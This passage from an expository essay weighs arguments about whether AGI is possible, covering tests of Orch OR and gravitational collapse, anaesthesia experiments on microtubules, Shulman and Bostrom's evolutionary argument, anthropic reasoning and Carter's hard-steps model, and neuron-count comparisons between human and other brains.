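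Nobody has tested Penrose's formula directly, because that would require putting a fairly heavy object in a superposition of places and watching it collapse. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) discusses a proposal by Penrose and others to use a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, whose superposition should collapse within 2 to 13 thousandths of a second. The largest molecules that physicists have put in a superposition in comparable experiments weigh about a hundred billion times less than the mirror.

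Donadi and colleagues instead looked for radiation that Diósi's version of the theory predicts. In that version, collapses constantly jostle particles, and charged particles give off radiation when jostled. The amount depends on *R*₀, the size of the region over which the theory spreads the mass of a nucleus. If the mass were concentrated at a single point, *E*<sub>G</sub> would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly. A smaller *R*₀ means faster collapse and more radiation.

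The team placed a germanium detector, shielded by copper and lead, in the Gran Sasso laboratory under a mountain in Italy, where rock blocks almost all cosmic rays. In about 62 days it recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range, compared with 506 predicted by a simulation of ordinary radioactivity in the equipment. Radiation from collapses could therefore account for few of the events, and the team concluded with 95 per cent probability that *R*₀ is larger than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres.

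Penrose's idea implies that *R*₀ should instead be about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in the germanium crystal, because quantum and thermal motion spreads each nucleus over that distance. By the team's formula, a value that small would have produced more than 100,000 extra events. The result therefore excludes Diósi's equation combined with Penrose's way of setting *R*₀. The ordinary explanation is that there was no such radiation and the simulation slightly underestimated the background.

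Later experiments have set stricter limits. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and several members of the Gran Sasso team, report that XENONnT, a liquid-xenon dark matter detector, has raised the minimum *R*₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. They stress that these experiments test Diósi's equation and not Penrose's formula for the collapse time, which doesn't by itself predict radiation.

The effect on Orch OR depends on how its supporters fill in the missing details. A larger *R*₀ spreads each nucleus more widely, so each tubulin contributes less gravitational energy. McQueen explains that with Diósi's equation and the Gran Sasso limit, a collapse after 25 milliseconds would need 4 × 10²³ tubulins in 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, millions of times more neurons than a brain has. He agrees that the result refutes this version of the theory, but says nobody ever held it.

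In Penrose's own version, a collapse changes the past as well as the present, so a particle turns out to have been in roughly one place all along. Because nothing jostles the particle, it doesn't radiate. This version has no exact mathematics yet, but McQueen thinks Penrose is entitled to wait for better concepts. That is a fair defence against the claim that the Gran Sasso experiment refuted Orch OR, though the lack of equations also makes the theory hard to support with any experiment.

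Penrose's way of setting *R*₀ causes another difficulty, unrelated to radiation. The estimate of 20,000 neurons assumes that the mass of each nucleus is confined to a radius of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. Even in a cold germanium crystal, motion spreads a nucleus over a distance 2,000 times greater. If Penrose's method also applies to warm proteins, the original estimate of the number of tubulins is far too low.

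### Ultraviolet light in microtubules

Other research looks for quantum behaviour in microtubules themselves. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of the energy as light. When many tryptophan molecules are close together, they can share the energy of a photon and emit light faster than any of them would alone, an effect called superradiance.

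*Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports modelling that predicted strong superradiance in structures containing more than 100,000 tryptophans. The team then measured the quantum yield, the share of absorbed photons that a sample re-emits, in a salt solution. With light at 280 nanometres, the yield was 10.6 per cent for separate tubulin molecules and 17.6 per cent for microtubules. At 295 nanometres, the yields were 10.9 and 14.7 per cent. The team took the higher yields in microtubules as evidence of superradiance at ordinary temperatures.

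Some of the increase might have a simpler cause. Joining tubulins changes the surroundings of each tryptophan, which can affect how much energy it loses as heat. Microtubules also scatter light, and the team had to correct for this. Babcock and colleagues think changes in heat loss are an unlikely explanation, because separate tubulins gave off a smaller share of the light than free tryptophan did. Their model predicts that heat loss cancels most of the gain. In one large structure, ten times as many tryptophans raised the predicted yield by only about 1 per cent.

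Superradiance would still be very different from quantum computing. The equations for ordinary linked antennas give much the same emission rates as those of molecules sharing a single photon's energy. Superradiant states also lose their energy unusually quickly, whereas Orch OR needs states that last. Babcock and colleagues suggest that microtubules might carry signals or protect cells from ultraviolet damage, but they tested purified proteins, not living neurons.

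Another experiment measured how far energy from light travels along a microtubule. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the average distance was 6.6 nanometres, and that the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced it to 5.6 and 5.8. Supporters of Orch OR think this shows anaesthetics weakening a quantum process. The experimenters suggested that the drugs change how the protein shields electric charges from one another, which is an ordinary chemical effect. The distance is shorter than a single tubulin molecule, about 8 nanometres long, so it is little evidence that billions of tubulins could act together.

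### Microtubules and anaesthesia

Orch OR's most direct experimental support comes from anaesthesia. Gases with very different chemical structures can make people unconscious, and their strength closely follows how well they dissolve in oil. Supporters infer that the gases act in oily pockets inside proteins, and tubulin has such pockets. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* adds that decades of work on receptors and ion channels have not produced a unified explanation of how anaesthetics work. Tubulin is therefore a reasonable candidate for where they act, but many other proteins also have oily pockets, and anaesthetics may act on several of them.

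If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay their effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this by exposing eight male rats to the anaesthetic isoflurane and timing how long each took to stop turning over when placed on its back. After an injection of epothilone B, a cancer drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight took longer. The people timing the rats didn't know which injections contained the drug.

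The rats may have become used to isoflurane. All the sessions without epothilone B came first, and the later sessions were closer together. In four other rats that never received epothilone B, the average time also rose by 69 seconds between the early and late sessions. After a 41-day break, it rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the treated rats after their injection.

Khan and colleagues argue that tolerance could explain at most 40 of the 69 seconds. Before the injection, the main group had been getting slightly faster, and sessions two days apart showed no significant rise. They may be right, but the study had no group of untreated rats on exactly the same schedule, which would be needed to settle the question. Leaving out eight unusual sessions also reduced the estimated effect to between 13 and 43 seconds.

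Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice, by other researchers using different microtubule drugs, broadly replicated the result. Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat study, says in *Conscious active inference II* that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" the result. The evidence from patients is more mixed. Khan and colleagues describe a study of breast cancer surgery in which patients who had received taxanes, another group of microtubule-stabilising drugs, needed more opioid painkillers but did not receive significantly more anaesthetic. Ma and Wang call for larger studies by independent laboratories, with the methods registered in advance.

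Even if these results hold up, they would show that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, not that quantum effects do. Neurons use microtubules to carry materials to their synapses, and anaesthetics affect microtubules by ordinary chemistry. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes experiments on mice in which the anaesthetic sevoflurane added phosphate groups to tau, a protein that helps hold microtubules together. A drug that stabilises microtubules might counteract such damage without any quantum process.

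An experiment that favoured the quantum explanation would have to detect a long-lived superposition in a living brain and show that it disappears when the animal loses consciousness. It would also have to show that this disappearance causes the loss of consciousness, because anaesthetics change many things in a cell at once.

### Nuclear spins and other proposals

The physicist Matthew Fisher avoids much of the decoherence problem by focusing on the nuclei of phosphorus atoms. Each nucleus has a property called spin, which makes it behave like a tiny magnet and interacts only weakly with its surroundings. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) gives his estimates that a superposition of these spins could last about one second in solution and about 10⁵ seconds, or a little over a day, inside a cluster of calcium and phosphate called a Posner molecule. Fisher proposes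 that entangled clusters in different neurons could release calcium together and so coordinate the neurons' firing.

In Fisher's proposal, the spins would stay entangled for more than long enough to affect neurons, but the isolation that protects them also makes it hard for them to do so. Each step from entangled spins to a nerve impulse needs experimental support. The proposal uses standard quantum mechanics, so even if it is correct, it would not make anything in the brain uncomputable.

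Experiments with xenon have encouraged interest in nuclear spin. Xenon is an anaesthetic, and its isotopes have almost identical chemistry, but only some of them have nuclear spin. In 2018 Na Li and colleagues reported that isotopes with spin were weaker anaesthetics in mice. Ordinary chemistry cannot easily explain the difference, since the isotopes' masses differ by only a few per cent. If other laboratories confirm the result, spin may influence a chemical reaction in the brain, as it may in the magnetic sense of some birds. That would be a quantum effect on brain function, but a computer could simulate it.

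Some quantum theories of mind don't need long-lived superpositions. The physicist Henry Stapp replied to Tegmark in a paper with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). He welcomed rapid decoherence because his theory depends on it. In that theory, a person's thoughts influence the brain through quantum effects different from those a quantum computer uses. Decoherence times are therefore not evidence against Stapp's theory, but he still needs evidence that thoughts influence the brain in a way that known physics doesn't already explain.

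### Whether Orch OR would make AGI impossible

Wiest, Hameroff and Penrose can make a reasonable case for taking Orch OR seriously. Tegmark did not analyse their model, and no experiment has tested Penrose's formula for the collapse time. Anaesthetics bind to tubulin, and drugs that act on microtubules seem to change how quickly animals lose consciousness, as the theory predicted. Ma and Wang describe Wiest's philosophical argument that an entangled state is a single whole in a way that a collection of separate neurons is not, which might explain why a person's experience is unified. Wiest also argues that if the collapse of this state affects how neurons fire, consciousness has effects that natural selection could favour.

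Orch OR could make AGI impossible only if human brains contained the uncomputable process it proposes. The experiments on light and anaesthesia suggest at most that microtubules have interesting optical properties and play some part in anaesthesia. None has shown billions of tubulins in a shared superposition, or a collapse caused by gravity. It would be even harder to show that the results of such a collapse are uncomputable, because a finite set of results could look random whether or not anything uncomputable had influenced them. Penrose's main reason for expecting uncomputable results is still the Gödel argument.

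General intelligence would also have to depend on the process. Orch OR is mainly a theory of consciousness, which is not part of the definition of AGI. If consciousness affects behaviour, as Wiest suggests, intelligence would have some connection to the collapses, but something else might be able to produce the same effect on behaviour. The anaesthesia experiments can't settle this, because a rat under isoflurane stops doing almost everything. Its failure to turn over therefore doesn't show which brain processes intelligence requires. Depriving the rat of oxygen would have much the same result, but that wouldn't show that a machine needs oxygen to think.

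The case against AGI also requires that no built system could have the process or a substitute for it, and Orch OR gives this claim little support. The theory relies on proteins and gravity, neither of which is unique to brains. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) even proposes microtubules as a material for building quantum computers. If Hameroff and Penrose are right, engineers could still try to make a device out of tubulin, or out of another material whose quantum state collapses in the same way. They would have to keep billions of molecules in a single superposition, which may be too difficult for anyone to do, but according to Orch OR every conscious brain does this at body temperature.

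## Whether human intelligence was an evolutionary accident

A person could accept that the brain runs on ordinary, computable physics and still doubt that engineers will ever match it. As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth, and that may have taken a great deal of luck. If it did, engineers might never find a way to reproduce it. Supporters of AGI often argue from the same history that if a process without foresight could produce intelligence, people with foresight should be able to as well.

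### The evolutionary argument

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought the existence of several intelligent animals should give AI researchers similar confidence. Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

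Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, divide the argument from evolution into two. The argument from problem difficulty is that if evolution, a blind process, found a design for intelligence, workable designs can't be extremely rare, so engineers will probably find one by some method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on a particular method. Programmers can already imitate natural selection by generating many variants of a program, testing them, and breeding from the best, so they should get results similar to nature's once computers are fast enough to do as much of this as nature did.

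Both arguments assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" to evolve, meaning that it didn't take extraordinary luck. The argument from problem difficulty also assumes that engineers can do whatever was non-hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the second assumption needs its own evidence, and that anyone optimistic enough about engineers wouldn't need an argument from evolution.

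Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. Natural selection can only build on small changes that help an organism now, whereas people can use theory and plan ahead. Shulman therefore treats the difficulty of evolving something as an upper bound on the difficulty of engineering it. But this bound is useful only if people know roughly how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve, and they may not be able to work that out from a single case on one planet.

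### The cost of replaying evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems within a single year. They measured this in FLOPS, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. Their calculation has three parts:

1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Allowing ten times as many to cover all other animals gives 10²⁵.
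2. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. Fitting a billion years into one year means running the simulation 10⁹ times faster than life.
3. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOPS. A model that treats neurons in groups might need a thousand times less, and a highly detailed one might need about 10¹⁰.

They give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, although the numbers they list multiply to about 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, and at that rate it would take about 120 years to get from 10¹⁶ to 10³⁴ and almost 190 to reach 10⁴⁴. Fugaku, which ran the mouse cortex simulation, is still more than 10¹⁶ times too slow to reach 10³⁴.

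A well-designed search could need far less computation than evolution did. Natural selection favours intelligence only when its benefits outweigh the extra energy it requires and the slower growth to adulthood. Much of selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Programmers could select for intelligence directly and avoid most of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 25 orders might already make the project feasible with the simpler neuron models, but a saving of only 5 would leave it infeasible for the foreseeable future.

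The estimate also leaves out the computing power needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. Simulating a physically exact world would be infeasible, and testing robots in the real world could take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom think simpler, artificial surroundings would probably work better than a copy of nature, because programmers could design them to reward reasoning.

Human ancestors account for very little of the estimated computation. Before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, so human brains contained at most one ten-millionth of the 10²⁵ neurons in the estimate. Replaying only the six million years since people and chimpanzees shared an ancestor would take about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOPS to finish in a year with the 1,000-FLOPS neuron model, less than a billionth of what replaying the whole history would take with the same model. But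 programmers would need a working simulation of an ape's brain to start from.

All these figures assume that simulating evolution on one Earth would be enough to produce intelligence. If evolution typically needs a trillion planets to produce one intelligent species, reliably repeating it would take a trillion times as much computation. The arguments from evolutionary algorithms and from problem difficulty therefore both depend on how lucky Earth was.

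### Why every civilisation sees a success

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In the first, many simple designs for intelligence exist, and a smooth series of small improvements leads from the earliest nervous systems to brains like ours, so most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces it.

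Every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether that was likely or a rare accident. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems that its evolution was likely.

Shulman's slides compare intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way around. Suppose one theory predicts sonar on 1 per cent of planets with civilisations and another predicts it on all of them. A civilisation that finds sonar on its planet should multiply the odds of the second theory over the first by 100. This reasoning works because a civilisation could easily have existed on a planet without sonar. It doesn't work for intelligence, because every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its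 planet.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether the existence of people is any evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) holds that each person should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers in some group, called a reference class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that a person's own existence favours theories under which more observers exist.

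Suppose 1,000 planets have life, and two theories about them seem equally likely at first. In one, intelligence is easy to evolve, and 500 of the planets produce a civilisation. In the other, it is hard to evolve, and only one planet does. Each civilisation has the same number of people.

| Theory | Civilisations | Probability before | After SSA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is easy | 500 | 50% | 50% | 99.8% |
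| Intelligence is hard | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.2% |

With SSA, and members of civilisations as the reference class, the probabilities don't change, because under both theories every member of the class finds that intelligence evolved on their planet. With SIA, the odds of the easy theory are multiplied by 500 because it implies 500 times as many people, so its probability becomes 500/501.

The result under SSA depends on the reference class. If Earth counted as a random sample from all planets with life, finding a civilisation on it would be 500 times as likely under the easy theory, and SSA would agree with SIA. The usual objection to this naive reading of evolutionary history is that a planet without a civilisation has nobody on it to do the sampling.

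The tie under SSA also requires a universe large enough for both theories to produce a civilisation somewhere. In a universe with only 10²⁵ planets, odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would almost certainly mean no civilisations, so the existence of even one would be overwhelming evidence against those odds. They are plausible only if the universe is vastly larger than the part astronomers can see, which astronomers haven't ruled out. Odds of 1 in 10²⁰ wouldn't require such a large universe, and they would still be a serious obstacle to repeating evolution on a computer.

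SIA makes the evolutionary argument look very strong, but it has other consequences that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence made the 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ theory a trillion trillion times as likely as its rival, someone who accepted SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. That person would also have to be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if they had previously given this any chance at all. Many philosophers think nobody should be able to learn so much about the universe just by noticing that they exist.

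In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose an alternative to both rules. They multiply the probability that a particular person, Alice, exists by the probability that a random draw from the population would pick her. Extra observers raise the first probability and lower the second. In the example of the 1,000 planets, the two effects cancel if the draw is from members of civilisations, and the odds stay even. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough, but they leave a formal theory of this to later work.

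Another objection is Whitmire's argument about the origin of life, which appears in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026). He says that people should judge how probable evidence was before it came about, not afterwards. On this view, life was more likely to appear on Earth if life starts easily, so its appearance is evidence that it does. This would be right if somebody had chosen Earth in advance and then waited to see what happened, but people ask about Earth because they live on it. If the evidence is only that life began on some planet, that may have been nearly certain whether or not life starts easily, and the dispute about reference classes arises again.

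### Evidence from other branches of life

A civilisation's ancestors must have evolved everything that intelligence requires, but other species on its planet need not have evolved any of it separately. When they have, the selection effect can't easily account for it.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. People and octopuses each evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago respectively, are also fairly clever. Shulman and Bostrom infer that getting from the first nervous systems to animals like these probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

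Luck may still have played a part. The shared ancestor may already have had some rare feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many separate lines, but they all use opsins, a family of proteins those lines inherited from a common ancestor. The later step from clever animals to people may also have taken luck. An octopus's brain might be impossible to extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't easily be turned into a general reasoner.

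Nobody has found a second species that independently reached human-level intelligence. That isn't strong evidence that the last stage in the evolution of human intelligence was improbable, because the first species to build a technological civilisation may prevent others from following. It would already occupy the niche they would need, and it could drive its closest competitors extinct.

### Hard steps and the time Earth has left

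In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to estimate how likely intelligence was to evolve, based on when humans appeared. The Earth was about five billion years old, and he expected it to be habitable for about ten billion in total. The time evolution takes depends on biology and the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, so he saw no reason for the two to be similar. If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a star lasts, humans should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. He concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer than a star's lifetime to evolve, and that humans exist because Earth was one of the rare planets where it happened in time.

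*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends the assumption that unrelated timescales are rarely close. Of about 3,000 kinds of radioactive nucleus, only 38, or 1.3 per cent, have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year. But radioactive half-lives vary over an enormous range, and nobody knows whether evolutionary waiting times vary as much. The comparison also doesn't show that the timescales of evolution and the Sun are unrelated.

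Carter's model treats the evolution of intelligence as a series of steps that must happen in order. A hard step is one whose expected waiting time is long compared with *T*, the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose there are *n* hard steps, and that once the previous step is complete, step *i* has a small constant chance λ<sub>i</sub> of happening in each unit of time. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is approximately

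λ₁λ₂…λ<sub>n</sub> *t*<sup>n</sup>/*n*!,

because each step has a chance of about λ<sub>i</sub>*t* of happening somewhere in that period, and only one of the *n*! possible orders is the right one.

Observers exist only on planets that completed the steps by time *T*. For those planets, the chance of having finished by an earlier time *t* is the expression above divided by its value at *T*, which is (*t*/*T*)<sup>n</sup>. The average finishing time is therefore

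∫₀<sup>T</sup> *t* · (*n* *t*<sup>n−1</sup>/*T*<sup>n</sup>) d*t* = *nT*/(*n* + 1).

The λs cancel, so the answer depends on the number of hard steps but not on their difficulty. On successful planets, the steps are also evenly spaced on average, like points scattered at random along a line. They leave *n* + 1 gaps with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1), including the gap between the last step and the end of habitability.

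If people arrived halfway through Earth's habitable period, *n*/(*n* + 1) is 1/2, which suggests one hard step. If they arrived four-fifths of the way through, the fraction is 4/5, which suggests four steps. In general, the estimate for *n* is the time elapsed divided by the time remaining.

Carter estimated that people appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime, and he proposed one or two hard steps. Later scientists realised that the brightening Sun would make Earth uninhabitable for complex life long before it burned out. Many estimated that about a billion years remained, because they expected warming to speed up rock weathering, which would remove carbon dioxide from the air until plants starved.

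*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) uses recent evidence that weathering responds less to temperature than scientists had assumed. In most versions of its model, plants survive until heat kills them, up to 1.86 billion years from now. The model is simple and uses global averages, and other estimates of weathering would still give plants less time.

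| Estimate | Time elapsed (billion years) | Time remaining (billion years) | Suggested hard steps | Chance of arriving this early with seven hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter in 1983 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Common later estimate | 4.4 | 1 | 4.4 | 24% |
| Longest in Graham and colleagues | 4.4 | 1.86 | 2.4 | 8% |

### What the timing can't tell

The timing gives only a rough limit on the number of hard steps. If people arrived four-fifths of the way through the habitable period, the chance of arriving that early or earlier is 80 per cent with one hard step, 41 per cent with four and 21 per cent with seven. With twenty it is about 1 per cent, and with a hundred it is about 2 in 10 billion. With only one hard step, the chance of arriving at least that late is 20 per cent, so a single hard step wouldn't be surprising either. In his slides, Shulman settles on a range from zero to seven.

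A small number of hard steps doesn't mean that intelligence is common. As Graham and colleagues note, even a single step could be arbitrarily improbable. Passing two steps with a one in a million chance each is less likely than passing seven with a one in ten chance each, but the model's estimate of the number of steps would be lower in the first case.

The economist Robin Hanson used an example to explain why the timing of evolutionary steps doesn't show whether a step was difficult or practically impossible. Someone has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails, but among the few who succeed, the three hardest locks take about the same time on average, because none of them could have taken long. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average in the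 successful attempts.

The dates also do little to show which events were hard steps. Life may have begun almost immediately after Earth became habitable or as much as 800 million years later, depending on how scientists interpret the oldest rocks. Graham and colleagues consider a case with two hard steps in which Earth stays habitable for another 1.86 billion years. They find that the timing would be evidence against the origin of life being a hard step only if life began within about 80 million years, and even then they call the conclusion very tentative.

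The most useful result for AI is that, if there were four hard steps and the last occurred only recently, the chance that another fell within the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is about 0.4 per cent. Under this model, a long chain of extremely improbable events between apes and people is therefore very unlikely. However, the model is quite consistent with one such event, which would be enough for a sceptic's argument.

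The model can also miss some kinds of luck entirely. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that only a few early designs can lead to human-level intelligence. Whichever design comes first takes over and prevents the others from developing. On a planet that started with one of those few designs, evolution would then proceed at an ordinary pace, so the dates would not show how lucky the planet had been.

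### Whether there were any hard steps

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he could think of no reason why people should have arrived so late, but geologists can think of several. Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) that Earth was unsuitable for people until recently, so the delay may have had little to do with improbable events.

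Their main example is oxygen. Earth's air had almost none until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago, and oxygen didn't settle near its present level until 400 to 420 million years ago. People need more than half the present level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need nearly 90 per cent of it. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth for only about the last 9 per cent of its history. Complex cells and animals also need oxygen, though much less of it.

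Supporters of hard steps usually point to events that seem to have happened only once. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of human beings. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that these events are spaced fairly evenly, as Carter's model predicts. But they give three reasons why a probable event might look unique:

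- **Lost evidence.** Other lines may have made the same transition and died out. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria, much as the ancestors of plants had done more than a billion years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If it had lived and died out in the distant past, scientists would probably never have learned that the event happened twice.
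- **Competition.** The first organisms to make a transition may fill the available space and leave no opening for others.
- **Changed conditions.** A successful group may destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. Life probably began without oxygen, and then filled the air with it.

Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but don't claim to have refuted it. Their alternative assumes that oxygen was likely to rise within the time available, and they concede that if it wasn't, its rise would amount to a geological hard step. They suggest that the rise was more or less bound to happen once photosynthesis had evolved, but its pace could be quite different on other planets. Telescopes may eventually test the alternative, because if there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common in the air of old, Earth-like planets with the right starting conditions.

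Papers from 2026 treat the question as open. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) presents the work of Mills and colleagues as an alternative to hard steps, and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that Mills and colleagues have criticised an assumption behind a 2021 model. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) still uses Carter's reasoning to warn that life's early start on Earth doesn't prove that life starts easily. None of these passages replies to the argument about oxygen.

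If Mills and colleagues are right, the four billion years before people appeared are weak evidence of how hard it is to design a mind. Much of that time went into changing the atmosphere, which an engineer doesn't have to do. Their argument removes one reason to think that intelligence was a fluke, but it doesn't show that good designs for intelligence are easy to find.

### What an accident would leave in the brain

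Even if the pessimists are right that human intelligence was an extremely improbable accident, the improbability is a fact about how brains came to exist, not a property of the brains themselves. An identical brain would think in exactly the same way if such brains had evolved on every planet in the galaxy. The accident therefore can't be a special ingredient that makes AGI impossible, and whether a machine could have human intelligence depends on what that intelligence is.

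A lock's combination can be hard to find, but it is no harder to copy than any other number of the same length. Someone trying numbers at random may need millions of attempts to open a lock with a long combination, while someone who watches the owner open it needs only one.

Human reproduction already copies the result of evolution without repeating the improbable events of the past four billion years. Every child grows a brain from a single cell through ordinary chemistry, in about nine months followed by years of development.

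A result can be extremely unlikely to arise by chance and still be easy to copy. Odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ are about the same as the odds of correctly guessing 3,300 coin tosses in a row, because 2³³²² is roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Blind guessing would almost certainly fail, but anyone who saw the results could record them in 3,300 bits, about as much information as a few lines of text. A human genome can hold nearly two million times as much. Each additional toss doubles the number of possible sequences a blind search faces but adds only one bit to copy.

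The lucky choices would work only together with everything that ordinary selection had supplied, so a short list of them might not be enough to explain intelligence. Nobody knows which parts of the genome or the brain they correspond to, and finding them could take a great deal of biology. But people already have human brains and genomes to study, and the odds against human intelligence evolving don't measure how hard it is to understand.

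### What it would still mean for engineers

If human intelligence was an evolutionary accident, how much that matters for AGI depends on how engineers try to build it. If they emulate a brain, they face the same problems of measurement and computing power however unlikely its evolution was. If they design a mind from scratch, they lose some reassurance, because they can no longer argue that a blind process found a good design and so good designs must be fairly common.

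It would also matter which step was improbable. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, it would have almost no bearing on AI, since engineers already have computers and don't need to invent metabolism. An improbable step in the design of the first nervous systems would be more relevant, though engineers can study living neurons. The worst case for a designer would be a single improbable step between apes and people. If the hard steps all came much earlier, Shulman suggests in his slides, human-level AI might arrive with little warning after machines as clever as a mouse or a chimpanzee.

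Even then, a step that was hard for evolution could be easy for engineers. Natural selection can get stuck when every small change to an organism makes it worse, even if a large change would make it much better. Engineers can make the large change at once. They also know that at least one solution exists, the human brain, and they can study it and use records of human thought to train and test their machines. None of this guarantees success, because the step that was improbable in evolution might be the last one researchers understand.

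A sceptic who argues that people can't build AGI because human intelligence was an evolutionary accident would also have to claim that nobody will ever learn enough from brains to copy that intelligence, and that no other method of finding a design will work. Landgrebe and Smith make claims of this kind, but they base them on the complexity of the brain, which would be just as great if intelligence had evolved easily.

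## How different the human brain is from other brains

If human intelligence depends on something no machine could have, this may show up as a difference between human brains and those of less intelligent animals. Finding no such difference wouldn't rule out a special ingredient, because human thought could require something that all brains have. Penrose and Hameroff's theory, for example, relies on microtubules, which rats and worms also have, so it doesn't predict anything unusual in human anatomy. But an ingredient that rats share can't explain why people can learn algebra and rats can't, so there must be some other explanation, which biologists can look for.

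### Counting neurons

Whales and elephants have larger brains than people, so researchers used to explain human abilities by the size of the brain relative to the body. By that measure, the human brain is seven to eight times as large as expected for a mammal of our size. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) argues that the measure is misleading, because capuchin monkeys score higher on it than gorillas, yet gorillas do better on cognitive tests. The paper suggests that the great apes, rather than humans, are the exceptions, because their bodies are unusually large for primates with brains of that size.

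She and her colleague Roberto Lent developed a way to count a brain's cells. They break the tissue down into a uniform liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely, count the nuclei in small samples, and use a stain to tell which ones came from neurons. The counts showed that the relationship between brain mass and number of neurons differs between groups of mammals. In rodents, brain mass grows in proportion to the number of neurons raised to the power of 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. In primates the power is 1.056, so such a brain is only 11 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain therefore has 3.7 billion neurons, while the 75-gram brain of a capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion.

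Herculano-Houzel used these rules to predict what a 1.5-kilogram brain would contain.

| Billions of neurons | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

The human total is within 8 per cent of the prediction for a primate, and she concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. The match is worse for the cortex, which has about a third fewer neurons than predicted. If an overgrown cortex made humans special, we would expect it to have more neurons than predicted. The cortex accounts for 82 per cent of the human brain's mass but only 19 per cent of its neurons, a share similar to that in many other mammals. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that some other primates have more cortical neurons than humans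 do for each neuron outside the cortex and cerebellum.

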